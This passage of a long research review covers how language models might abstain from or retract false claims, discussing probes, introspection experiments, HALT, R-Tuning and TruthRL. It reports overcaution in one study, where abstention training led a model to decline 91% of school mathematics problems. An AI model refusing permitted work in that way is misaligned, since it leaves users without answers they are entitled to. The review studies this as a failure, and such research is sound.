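An AUROC of 0.90 still allows many mistakes. At a threshold where the probe wrongly flagged 10% of true details, it caught 72% of the false ones. In an answer with 80 true details and 20 false ones, the probe would flag about 14 of the false ones and 8 of the true ones.

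Errors in the labels make these figures less reliable. Obeso and colleagues had a person check 50 labels, and the person agreed with 84% of them. Their procedure also labelled a detail false when the search was inconclusive, so the probe may have partly learned to recognise obscure facts. False claims that connect real names are also difficult, because each name is genuine on its own. Aberdeen is a real place, for example, and the error is in saying that Thorvald was born there.

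Software can act on such a signal even when the model does not. In one test, the software stopped the answer as soon as any token scored above a threshold and replaced it with "I don't know". Without this system, Llama-3.3-70B answered 76.1% of SimpleQA questions and got 27.9% of those right. With it, the model answered 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from about 55% to 9%, and right answers fell from 21% to 10%. Obeso and colleagues consider that loss of right answers too great for practical use.

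Stopping the answer replaces a claim the model had committed to with an abstention. This is possible only because the software can discard text before the user sees it. In a long answer, the software could instead insert a flag or ask the model to reconsider. Prasad and colleagues' system does the latter, using a probe that they also use as a training reward.

The model itself makes poor use of the information the probe detects. When the researchers asked models whether particular sentences in their long answers contained a hallucination, the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for short trivia answers.

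In one case, training the probe seemed to change what the model wrote. Asked to name a referee, the original Llama-3.3-70B confidently gave a wrong name. The version with slightly adjusted weights also gave a wrong name but immediately added, unprompted, "but I cannot confirm this", although the researchers had trained it only to detect false details. They present this as an anecdote and saw such changes only when they attached the probe to the last layer.

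### When a model disowns a word

A retraction might also depend on whether the text matches what the model had been about to write. Anthropic tested a similar idea in introspection research first published in 2025 and described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

The researchers showed a Claude model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, they asked whether Claude had meant to say that. Claude usually replied that the word was an accident.

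They then repeated the test, but added a direction representing "bread" to Claude's activations while it processed the original sentence, before the forced reply. Claude now accepted the word as its own more often and sometimes made up a reason for choosing it. In one conversation it gave an explanation, then backed away from it as too strange.

In one control, adding the direction for a different word had a smaller effect, so the disturbance alone does not explain the result. In another, adding the "bread" direction after the forced reply, during the question about that reply, did not have a similar effect. Claude's answer therefore depended partly on activations from before the word appeared. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and strongest slightly past the middle layer.

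The model could do this without monitoring itself. The added direction may make "bread" fit the conversation better, and the model may evaluate its words by how well they fit. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a similar objection to another experiment from the same research, in which models report concepts that researchers have inserted. It found that four open models often reported an insertion when the prompt was unusual but nothing had been inserted. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), open models could often detect an insertion but named the wrong concept.

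A check that compares a word with the activations before it could catch a planted word, like the disowned one, because the two conflict. The same check would miss a hallucination. When a model writes "Aberdeen" unaided, its earlier activations have already made the word likely. Models could therefore look better at catching planted errors than they are at catching their own.

Some retractions require no such comparison. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B off topic and found that it sometimes stopped and restarted its answer. When they gave the off-topic openings to an unsteered copy of the model, it restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% under steering, so reading the text was enough to trigger a restart. However, the openings came from answers in which the model had corrected itself, and an off-topic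 passage is much easier to spot than a wrong birthplace.

### A readable signal may not be one the model uses

A probe can detect information that plays no part in what the model does next. Kumaran and colleagues showed this by blanking out the answer in Gemma's prompt, which left the model almost unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. They then restored the original activations at one position at a time. Restoring them at the line break just after the answer recovered about 74% of the ability. Restoring them at the next token or later positions recovered none of it, even though probes could read the same information there.

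Researchers can also make the reverse mistake of concluding that a component doesn't matter because the model works without it. Removing the information at the line break alone had no effect, because the last token of the answer also carried it.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) argue that a signal of errors in mathematical reasoning is "diagnostic, not causal". Their probe distinguished right solutions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.95 in Qwen2.5-3B, although the model's stated confidence was almost as high for wrong solutions (4.55 out of 5) as for right ones (4.87). Steering away from the error direction raised accuracy by at most four points, and patching in activations from correct solutions often lowered accuracy.

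The two tests measured different outcomes, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the belief experiments. Yuan and colleagues removed the error signal, hoping to improve the reasoning. In Yang and Jia's experiments, steering the model towards "incorrect" produced retractions, and steering it the other way suppressed them. A test comparable to Yang and Jia's would strengthen the error signal and count how often the model takes back a step.

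The 0.95 may also be due in large part to the difficulty of the problems. When Yuan and colleagues used the probe to choose among 12 solutions to the same problem, the 3B model scored 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. A probe that could reliably detect a wrong solution should have done much better.

Model size is a further limit. The models steered in the belief and role experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Yang and Jia also probed Llama-3.1-70B, where belief still predicted retraction better than correctness did, but less strongly than in the smaller models. They did not report steering the 70B model.

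Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) report the closest result at a larger scale in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. In three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, they built a direction from each model's stated confidence after it proposed an answer. Steering towards low confidence raised the probability that the next word would be one like "Wait" or "But" by 36 to 42 percentage points, and steering towards high confidence lowered it by 22 to 34 points. However, about 87% of the reasoning traces contained only one distinct answer, so most of this backtracking rechecked an answer rather than replacing it.

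### Before the claim and after it

When these signals appear matters for abstention. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), steering at the last token of an answer, or at the line break after it, changed the confidence a model later stated, but steering at the answer's first token, or just before it, did not. The model's assessment of its answer seems to form only once the answer is complete.

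A model has to decide whether to abstain before it answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers built high- and low-confidence directions from activations at the end of the prompt, before there was an answer to assess. Steering with these directions changed how often the model abstained.

Abstaining and retracting may therefore depend on different internal states. Training could make a model respond more to low confidence at the end of a question without changing how it responds to a claim it has finished writing. The experiments do not establish this, because one measured stated confidence, the other measured abstention, and neither counted retractions. A test would train a model to abstain, then check both its internal belief and its behaviour after it writes something false.

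## What abstention training teaches, and whether it reaches the middle of an answer

Training changes how a model continues the texts in its training examples. How it continues other texts depends on how well it generalises. Whether abstention training helps a model back out of a claim therefore depends partly on where its training examples have it start from. In the biography of Agnes Thorvald, the model could face any of three prefixes:

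- **The question alone.** The model has written nothing and can still decline the whole request.
- **The question and true text.** The model has written that Thorvald was a Scottish botanist. It can still stop, or leave out her birthplace.
- **The question and a false claim.** The model has written that Thorvald was born in Aberdeen. It can no longer abstain from that claim.

The best-known methods of training abstention give the model worked examples to imitate. They include R-Tuning and the "I don't know" (IDK) method from *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024). Both deal with whole questions, while HALT deals with parts of an answer. The table shows what each method's examples teach the model to do next.

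| Training examples | After the question alone | After true text | After a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDK | Answer or decline | Finish the answer | No examples |
| R-Tuning, main version | Give the right answer | Add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" | No examples |
| HALT | Begin or decline | Continue, skip a detail or stop | No examples |
| HALT with marked steps | Begin, marking the step if it is wrong | Continue, marking the next step if it is wrong | Continue, marking every step |

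### Declining the whole question

To build the "I don't know" (IDK) training set, Cheng and colleagues sampled ten answers to each trivia question from Llama-2-7B-chat. They paired the question with one of those answers if all ten were right, and with a fixed refusal if any were wrong. After training, the model either answered correctly or rightly declined on up to 79% of test questions. It also refused some questions it could answer, as expected given that the training set treated even nine right answers out of ten as not knowing.

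A second version of the training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), did include false claims. DPO uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. When the model didn't know the answer to a question, the researchers marked a refusal as preferred and the model's own wrong answer as rejected. This lowers the probability of the whole wrong answer, including any words after the false claim, but it gives the model no example of what to write after the claim instead.

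R-Tuning seems closer to what a model needs to retract a claim, because its main version adds "I am unsure" after an answer. Zhang and colleagues first had the model answer each question and noted whether it was correct. They then wrote the correct answer into every training example, followed by "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The training examples therefore never show "I am unsure" after a false answer, but in use the flag follows the model's own answer, which may be false.

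Each question appears with only one answer, so the model never sees a true and a false answer to the same question with different flags. It could learn which questions it tends to get wrong and ignore the answer. In another version, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used "I am unsure" for the half of the questions whose answers varied most, without checking whether any were correct. These labels generally worked better than the original ones, which is consistent with the model judging only the question.

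Only a variant that replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty trains the model to decline. In later papers, "R-Tuning" often refers to this kind of training.

Zhang and colleagues describe refusal as a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. Their main measure was average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On questions from unfamiliar domains in one dataset, R-Tuning raised average precision from 64.1% to 77.3% for LLaMA-13B but lowered it from 78.1% to 74.6% for LLaMA-7B. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites findings that abstention learned through fine-tuning generalises poorly across domains and that further fine-tuning can erode it.

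Abstention training can transfer badly to other tasks. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 answers to each question in a general-knowledge dataset and trained a model to reply "I don't know" wherever all 256 were wrong. The trained model declined 91.3% of school-level mathematics problems and solved 2.4%, down from 83.0% before training. A version trained without refusals solved only 16.3%, so the fine-tuning had probably damaged the model's mathematics as well, and some of the refusals may have been justified.

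Even if a model's ability to refuse transferred perfectly to new subjects, that would not show that it could abandon an answer partway through, because tests on new questions still give the model only the question, before it has written any of the answer.

### HALT and stopping before an error

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* extends abstention into the answer itself. The researchers prepared the training examples as follows:

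1. They showed a pretrained model four example questions with answers, then sampled five answers to a new question.
2. They split each answer into fragments. A fragment was a single statement in a biography, a step in a mathematics solution, a sentence in a medical answer or a line of code.
3. Llama 3 405B checked the fragments against the person's Wikipedia article or a reference solution.
4. They chose one of the answers by how many of its fragments were correct. Choosing a worse answer produces a more cautious model.
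5. In biographies, they deleted the wrong fragments. In the other three domains, where later steps depend on earlier ones, they replaced the first wrong fragment and everything after it with "Unsure from here".
6. They fine-tuned the model on the edited answers.

One question asks what fraction of a rectangle a triangle fills if both have a base of 8 and a height of 5. The most cautious training example gives the triangle's area, 20, and then ends with "Unsure from here". A less cautious one also gives the rectangle's area, 40, before stopping. The least cautious continues to the answer, one half.

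The researchers trained one Llama-3-70B model on all four domains with the most cautious setting. On average, 87% of the fragments it wrote were correct, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning on the reference answers. Completeness, the number of correct fragments divided by the number a full answer needs, was 25%, about half the level after standard fine-tuning.

Going roughly by these averages, for every 100 fragments needed for full answers, the standard model would write about 47 correct ones and 45 wrong ones, while the HALT model would write about 25 correct ones and 4 wrong ones. The HALT model avoids more than nine in ten of the errors but loses nearly half of the correct content.

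Some of this gain could come from writing less, since later claims tend to be less accurate. The researchers tested this by cutting a random number of fragments from the end of each training answer so the average length matched HALT's. They also trained models with the IDK method. The table gives F1 scores, which combine correctness and completeness, for Llama-3-70B.

| Training | Biographies | Mathematics | Medicine | Code |
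|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Random trimming | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| IDK | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| HALT | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

HALT scored higher than IDK in all four domains, and in 15 of 16 comparisons across four models. The gap is widest for code, where an IDK model must write the whole program or none of it. By the same measure, HALT's advantage over standard fine-tuning is much smaller, and on code it scored slightly lower than standard fine-tuning. HALT's main effect is to make answers more correct but less complete. In medicine, random trimming did just as well, so choosing where to stop seems to have added little.

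HALT therefore trains a model to stop after true text as well as after the question alone. But its training examples contain no false claims, apart from false fragments that the checking model missed. "Unsure from here" always comes just before the mistake the pretrained model made, so a trained model that writes it in the right place has avoided an error and has nothing to retract.

The same words would mislead readers if they came after an error. If the model wrote "She was born in Aberdeen in 1871. Unsure from here", the reader would reasonably assume that the doubt didn't apply to Aberdeen. A retraction has to refer back to the false claim, and nothing in these examples refers back to an earlier claim.

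HALT's editing also removes any retractions the pretrained model wrote. If a sampled mathematics solution made a mistake and then corrected it, the editing would cut both the mistake and the correction. The evaluation also counts everything after the first error as wrong, so HALT's published scores would not reveal any improvement in self-correction.

### Marking wrong steps instead of deleting them

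A variant of HALT keeps the first wrong step and everything after it in the training examples, but marks each of these fragments "Uncertain". The researchers tested it on mathematics, medicine and code. They left out biographies because a model could add uncertain statements without limit.

Correctness improved about as much as with ordinary HALT when the marked fragments were excluded. The full answers, including those fragments, were about as complete as after standard fine-tuning. For a reader who can check the doubtful parts, this is clearly better than a partial answer.

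It still trains flagging and not retraction. After a wrong step, each example continues with more steps that carry the same mark, so the model learns to continue with a warning. The first wrong step is also marked in every example, so the model never practises raising a doubt after it has stated something false without a warning, as it would need to after "She was born in Aberdeen".

### The threshold before and after a claim

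Whether a model should abstain depends on the penalty for being wrong. Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and abstaining scores 0. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than k/(1 + k), where k is the penalty for a wrong answer. The model should abstain below that threshold, which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. If a model has a 60% chance of being right about Aberdeen, including the claim gains 0.2 points on average with a penalty of 1 and loses 0.6 with a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it.

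Once the model has written "Aberdeen", scoring 0 by saying nothing is no longer possible. It can leave the claim, which has the expected score above, or retract it. The value of a retraction depends on how the scorer treats it. Suppose a false claim still costs c points after the model retracts it, because the reader has already seen it, and a true claim that the model retracts scores 0. Retracting is then worth −(1 − p) × c on average, which is better than leaving the claim when

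p < (k − c) ÷ (1 + k − c)

With a penalty of 3 for a false claim that stands, the thresholds are:

| Points lost for a false claim that the model retracts | Retract if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | Never |

If retracting a claim cancels the whole penalty for getting it wrong, a model should retract at the same confidence threshold at which it would abstain. The more of the penalty that remains, the surer the model should be that the claim is wrong before retracting it. Kalai and colleagues suggest extending their framework to biographies by counting any response with at least one falsehood as an error, in which case a retraction would not improve the score. They add, though, that it would be natural to consider how many errors there are.

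The other change is in p, the model's confidence in the claim. A model that follows the abstention rule writes only claims for which p is above the threshold. If p stays the same after it writes "Aberdeen", then under the same rule it should leave the claim in place. It has reason to retract only if p falls, for instance because the next sentence brings up Thorvald's childhood in Dundee.

Good judgement before a claim is therefore not enough for retraction, because the model also has to reassess the claim after writing it.

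### Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers during training, and a scorer rewards the better ones. The model therefore continues from its own false sentences, which the supervised methods mostly delete or never show it. If answers that retract a false claim score higher than answers that defend it, the model could learn to retract without anyone writing an example of a retraction.

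TruthRL, the method that Wei and colleagues propose, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. This is the rule above with a penalty of 1, so abstaining pays when the chance of being right is below 50%. For each question, the model writes several answers, and the training compares them:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of rewards in the group

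Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If one answer abstains and another is wrong, their rewards are 0 and −1 and their advantages are +1 and −1, so the model shifts towards abstaining. Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring gives both answers −1, so both advantages are 0. Wei and colleagues found that a model trained with this scoring almost stopped abstaining.

TruthRL reduced Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its right answers from 48.8% to 56.6% on a set of general-knowledge questions with search results supplied. On questions that almost none of the tested methods answered correctly, the trained model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%.

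Changing the reward for abstaining moves the threshold, and behaviour moved in the expected direction.

| Reward for abstaining | Abstain if the chance of being right is below | Questions on which the model abstained | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

This control may not be reliable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained TruthRL with different rewards in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* and found that the share of questions it answered barely changed.

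TruthRL's scoring probably doesn't encourage retraction. An answer that names Aberdeen, withdraws it and ends with "I don't know" would score one point higher than the false claim alone if the scorer treated it as an abstention. But in their published grading prompt, Wei and colleagues instruct the judge to mark any self-contradictory answer as wrong. If the scorer applied that rule during training, such an answer could score no better than an unretracted error, and retracting a true claim would lower the score by two points.

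The method also gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If an answer makes a false claim, retracts it and scores well, training reinforces the false claim along with the retraction. Answers that abstain from the start could offset this over many examples, but the reward does not distinguish them from answers that make a false claim and then retract it.

Wei and colleagues report how many answers were right, wrong or abstentions, but not how often a model made a claim and then withdrew it. They also prompt the model to reason before giving its final answer, so some abstentions may follow a wrong answer that it proposed and dropped in its reasoning. The published totals include both these and abstentions in which it never made a claim, without separating them.

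Other recent work has the same gap. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small model to decline unanswerable questions and then clarify the problem, and tracks the rates of abstention and correct clarification. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains agents that use search engines. Its reward for declining a question depends on how often the model could answer that question before this training, and is adjusted for how often the model currently declines. That reward would be the same whether the agent declined at once or first stated something false.

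### Stopping at any point

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to read a language model's activations at each token of a mathematics solution and estimate the chance that the final answer will be right. The network learns from every position in the model's own solutions, including positions after a mistake. When the estimate falls below the value of abstaining, the software stops the solution and withholds it.

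This worked better than deciding from the question alone or at a fixed point in the solution. Qwen2.5 solved 43% of a set of olympiad problems unaided. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, 91% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 75% for the best alternative. For Phi-3, which solved 16% unaided, the figures were 64% and 34%.

The network's estimate covers false text, but the software can only use it to stop generating. That is enough when the user never sees the solution. If the user is already reading the biography, stopping after "Aberdeen" leaves the false claim on the page.

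Davidov and colleagues also prove that stopping early can do worse than waiting if a solution that looks unpromising might still recover. A model that is good at correcting itself is more likely to reach the right answer after a mistake, so the same rule would stop it less often.

### Could abstention training sharpen a model's beliefs?

No published study seems to have measured how often a model retracts false claims before and after abstention training, although a limited search may have missed one. The argument that this training carries over to retraction therefore relies on indirect evidence.

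Abstention training would most plausibly improve retraction by changing a model's internal beliefs, which predict whether it will retract a claim. Yang and Jia found that training on examples of retraction made these beliefs match the facts more closely. Abstention training also depends on separating what a model knows from what it doesn't. If it made the model's beliefs more accurate, retraction might improve without any examples of it. In an anecdote from Obeso and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B volunteered a doubt about a wrong name after being trained to detect false details, which is a small sign that this could happen.

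TruthRL's results appear to support this idea, and Wei and colleagues conclude that their method improves a model's recognition of what it knows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested that interpretation by separating two ways of making fewer errors. A model can give better answers, or it can choose better which answers to withhold:

error rate = (wrong answers at first − net corrections − wrong answers withheld) ÷ answers given

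Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 wrong. After abstention training, it withholds 40 of those answers, 34 of which were wrong. The remaining 60 answers include 26 errors, an error rate of 43%. If training also turns a net three wrong answers into right ones, the rate falls to 38%.

These proportions are close to what Zhang, Wang and colleagues found. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong. When they instead used semantic entropy to withhold the original model's answers at the same rate, 84.6% of the withheld answers were wrong. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering better. By this measure, the trained model identified errors no better than an outside test applied to the original model.

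Training may still have made the information easier for the model to use. Semantic entropy needs several answers to each question, while a trained model abstains in a single attempt. When the researchers instead used the original model's token probabilities, which also need only one attempt, just 59.5% of the withheld answers were wrong. But this comparison concerns whether to answer a question, so it doesn't show that the model became better at recognising a false sentence it had written.

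### Reasons to doubt that it transfers

The simplest objection is that none of the IDK, R-Tuning and HALT examples withdraw a false claim, so a model could fit them perfectly without changing what it does after an error. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found a similar limit in training models to refuse harmful requests, which mainly changed the first few tokens of their answers.

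Abstention training may also rely on the wrong internal signal for retraction. It teaches a model to decline questions that it often gets wrong or answers inconsistently, but inconsistency hardly predicted retraction in Llama-3.1-8B.

There is also some direct evidence that models abstain less once a claim is in the conversation. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) compared models given no earlier answer with models given a confident one in an assistant turn. When the supplied evidence was neutral, the confident answer lowered abstention by 31.9 percentage points for Gemma and by 6.7 points for gpt-oss. If models were equally willing to abstain after any prefix, the earlier answer should have made little difference.

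When a user confidently insisted on an answer, by contrast, abstention rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5 but barely changed for Gemma. The two conditions differed in wording as well as in speaker, and the user asked the model to confirm the claim, which may itself have led the model to reply that it could not. The earlier answer was also in a separate turn. The experiment shows that abstention depends on what is already in the prefix, but it does not isolate the effect of a model's own false claim partway through an answer.

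On this evidence, training a model to decline whole questions seems unlikely to help much with retraction. HALT has a slightly better chance of helping because it teaches a model to change course partway through an answer. Reinforcement learning has the best chance of the three, provided the scorer rewards retractions, which TruthRL's scorer may not do.

### An experiment that would decide it

A direct test would train four versions of one model on the same questions. One would learn to decline whole questions, and another would be trained with HALT. A third would learn only to answer, as a control, because any fine-tuning can change how a model writes. The fourth would be trained on actual retractions, to show whether the test can detect an improvement.

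The researchers would need to test every version on the same false claims. Scoring each version on its own errors would be misleading, because abstention training changes which errors a model makes. Suppose the original model makes 40 errors and retracts 10, a recall of 25%. After training, it abstains from making 20 of those claims, including 8 that it would have retracted. It now retracts 2 of its 20 remaining errors, a recall of 10%, even though it responds to any given false claim as it did before.

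To avoid this, the researchers could collect wrong answers from the original model before training, selecting them as Yang and Jia did. They would put each one into the middle of an answer, have every version of the model continue from there, and sort the results into retractions, flags, stops and continuations. "Unsure from here" would count as a stop. The answer should break off where there is clearly more to write, so that a version can't avoid the test by ending its turn.

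The same test has to include true claims too. It should compare the gap between the retraction rates for false and true claims with the same gap in the control.

A test with about 330 false claims per version would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in recall from 25% to 35%. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 30%, it would need about 1,250 per version.

The researchers should also repeat the separate factual questions after training, in case a version has lost the knowledge it needs. They should retrain the belief probe for each version, because an old probe could miss information that the model still has. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that training a model for accuracy often weakened its own confidence signals, but a probe fitted to the new model could still separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as before.

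If the model's beliefs became more accurate and its retraction of false claims improved with them, abstention training would have helped partway through an answer, in the way its supporters would expect. If its beliefs improved but retraction did not, the model would need practice at acting on those beliefs. If the model abstained more but neither its beliefs nor its retraction changed, the training would have affected only its decision whether to make a claim.

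## Training models to retract

Some researchers have trained models on examples in which a mistake is followed by words that withdraw it, a pattern missing from the IDK, R-Tuning and HALT examples. This training makes models retract more often, but the benefit seems to depend on whose mistakes the model trains on. In the largest experiment on long factual answers, a detector separate from the text the model writes still determines when to reconsider a claim.

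### Early versions of the idea

In their 2023 paper on snowballing, Zhang, Press and colleagues proposed training models to retract by fine-tuning them on examples that contain a question, a wrong solution, a phrase such as "Sorry, that was incorrect", and then the right solution. They did not test the proposal.

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.2* (2024), Ye, Xu and colleagues pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems whose solutions included wrong steps, each followed immediately by a correction. Because the problems were artificial, a program could generate the errors and corrections. These models reasoned more accurately than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. The result left open whether an already trained model could learn to correct itself from a few thousand examples, and whether the method would work for facts as well as arithmetic.

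### Correction words in training data

Tsui proposes that ordinary models rarely correct their own errors because their training data contains few examples of correction. To check this, Tsui counted seven words and phrases that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", in fine-tuning datasets. In five common datasets, the median example contained none of them, and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two datasets of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

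The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the counts are per example and reasoning models write much longer texts. "But" and "However" also have many uses besides correction. A rate per thousand words would be fairer, though the median of zero in all five ordinary sets suggests that corrections are rare in them.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two passes through 5,306 short reasoning traces. The average blind spot, the shortfall in fixing errors in the model's own turn, fell from about 90% to 22%, a relative reduction of 76.0%. The table gives the underlying rates for the two mathematics datasets. Those for the model's own turn before training are calculated from the published blind spots.

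| Planted errors | Fixed in the model's turn, before | After | Fixed in the user's turn, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School-level problems | 1.9% | 36.3% | 65.2% | 55.6% |
| Harder problems | 2.0% | 23.2% | 18.1% | 29.5% |

After training, the model fixed far more errors in its own turn. On the school-level problems, however, it also fixed fewer errors in the user's turn, so part of the drop in the blind spot was not an improvement. If the model had still fixed 65.2% of the errors in the user's turn, the blind spot would have fallen to 44% instead of 35%.

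The gains appeared on mathematics problems, even though more than 98% of the traces came from other subjects, so the model probably learned a general habit rather than the knowledge needed for particular answers. It could also have learned to reason at greater length, although Tsui attributes a large share of the improvement to the corrections in the traces. Training on far more traces added little further improvement. Two Llama models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 600,000 reasoning traces showed an average reduction of 84.1%.

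As in Tsui's other experiments, the tests included no correct work that the fine-tuned model could have wrongly rejected.

### Practising on the model's own wrong answers

Yang and Jia measured false alarms, and they trained each model on wrong names it had produced itself. They took questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", wrote "is not the correct answer" after each wrong name and "is the correct answer" after each right one, and fine-tuned the model on these labeled answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, they used 1,934 examples from the Wikidata set and 1,550 from the Celebrity set. They then tested the model on new questions of the same kind.

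Each cell in the table gives the figures before and after training. The shares of right answers retracted are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model and questions | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wikidata | 25.8% → 84.5% | 2.8% → 23.6% | 90.1% → 78.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Celebrity | 14.8% → 90.3% | 4.4% → 10.2% | 77.2% → 89.9% |
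| Qwen2.5-7B, Wikidata | 11.2% → 79.3% | 1.5% → 15.7% | 88.2% → 83.5% |
| Olmo2-7B, Wikidata | 13.2% → 84.6% | 0.2% → 10.8% | 98.8% → 88.7% |

Recall rose by 59 to 76 percentage points, much more than the false alarm rate did, so the models did not just learn to reject everything. But the false alarms would be a serious problem in ordinary use. Half the answers in these test sets were wrong. If only one Wikidata answer in ten were wrong, and Llama retracted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the test, about 72% of its retractions would be of true answers, compared with about half before training.

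Some of the gain probably comes from making the model write anything after the name, since adding "is" had raised Llama's Wikidata recall to 57.4% without training. This effect cannot explain the gain on the Celebrity questions, where adding the word had made no difference.

The models' internal beliefs also became more accurate. When Yang and Jia applied their original probes to the fine-tuned models, the probes separated right answers from wrong ones better than before. Steering a fine-tuned model's belief still changed how often it retracted. They conclude that the training improved the models' judgement of their answers and didn't just teach them the wording of a retraction.

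Yang and Jia added correct names from their answer key to both the training and test sets, which weakens that conclusion. A model could do well partly by learning to accept names it would not have given and reject names it would have given. Testing the model only on right and wrong names it had produced itself would rule this out.

Yang and Jia also trained and tested on the same kind of question each time, and they leave longer requests, such as naming 15 politicians born in New York City, to future work. In a biography, a verdict after every claim would be tiresome to read, so the model would have to judge its claims silently and comment only on the false ones.

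### Practising on planted errors

Creating the errors artificially would take less work. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested this on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles, using three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Four fifths of the training solutions were correct. In the rest, a program replaced one to four steps, each with a wrong step followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. One wrong step gave the sum of 9,872 and 86,380 as 106,252 instead of 96,252. The models read the wrong steps during training but were not trained to write them.

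The trained models admitted planted errors much more often than natural ones, which were made by a version of each model trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen admitted 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma admitted 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones.

Qwen kept more of its ability on multiplication, where it flagged 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%. In a quarter of the uncorrected cases, it wrote that it had made a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

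The failure cannot be explained by planted errors being poor imitations of natural ones. In multiplication, Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 planted errors for each of 100 natural errors, and the exact natural error appeared among them at least once in 95% to 99% of cases. The difficulty of checking does not fully explain the failure either, because Qwen's largest drop came on Sudoku, where a move is easy to check against the rules.

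They blame the context in which the errors occur. The program placed its errors at random, often at steps the model would have got right. At those steps the model's own prediction conflicts with the text, so it could learn to write "I made a mistake" whenever it detects such a conflict. When the model makes an error itself, its prediction agrees with the text, so that cue is missing. This would also explain Yang and Jia's better results, since they trained on wrong names the models had actually chosen. However, the two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

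### The apology without the check

A model that admits a mistake and then repeats it has learned the wording of a correction without learning to fix the error. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports a similar gap between announcing a correction and making one. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write answers that began off topic, continued with a phrase such as "Wait, that's not right", and then answered the question. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on datasets containing between 10% and 90% of these answers.

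The researchers then steered the model off topic as it wrote. The more correction examples it had been trained on, the more often it stopped and restarted its answer, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. The steering continued after each restart, which may have limited how good a second attempt could be. The researchers had not trained the model under steering, and they tried only one training method on one model, so better training might still improve the second attempts.

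Tests of this kind of training therefore need to check whether the model withdraws the right claims and whether any replacements it offers are true, rather than count its apologies.

### Rewarding repairs with probes

Reinforcement learning can train a model on its own mistakes and score whole repairs instead of phrases. But it is expensive because somebody or something has to check each repair. Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, replaced most of that checking with probes that read a model's activations. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards and applied it to Google's Gemma 3 12B.

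Training the probes first required labelled data. Gemma wrote long answers to about 21,000 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, extracted about five million checkable claims and searched the web for evidence. It found 23% of them unsupported. Gemma then tried to repair each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the attempts. About 69% of the retractions succeeded, but only 15% of the corrections did, because a correction needs a true replacement, which Gemma often did not have.

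The training then works as follows:

1. The model writes a long answer to a prompt about a subject such as medicine or law.
2. One probe marks where each checkable claim begins and ends. Another estimates the chance that the claim is false, and the system treats the claim as doubtful if the estimate is at least 70%.
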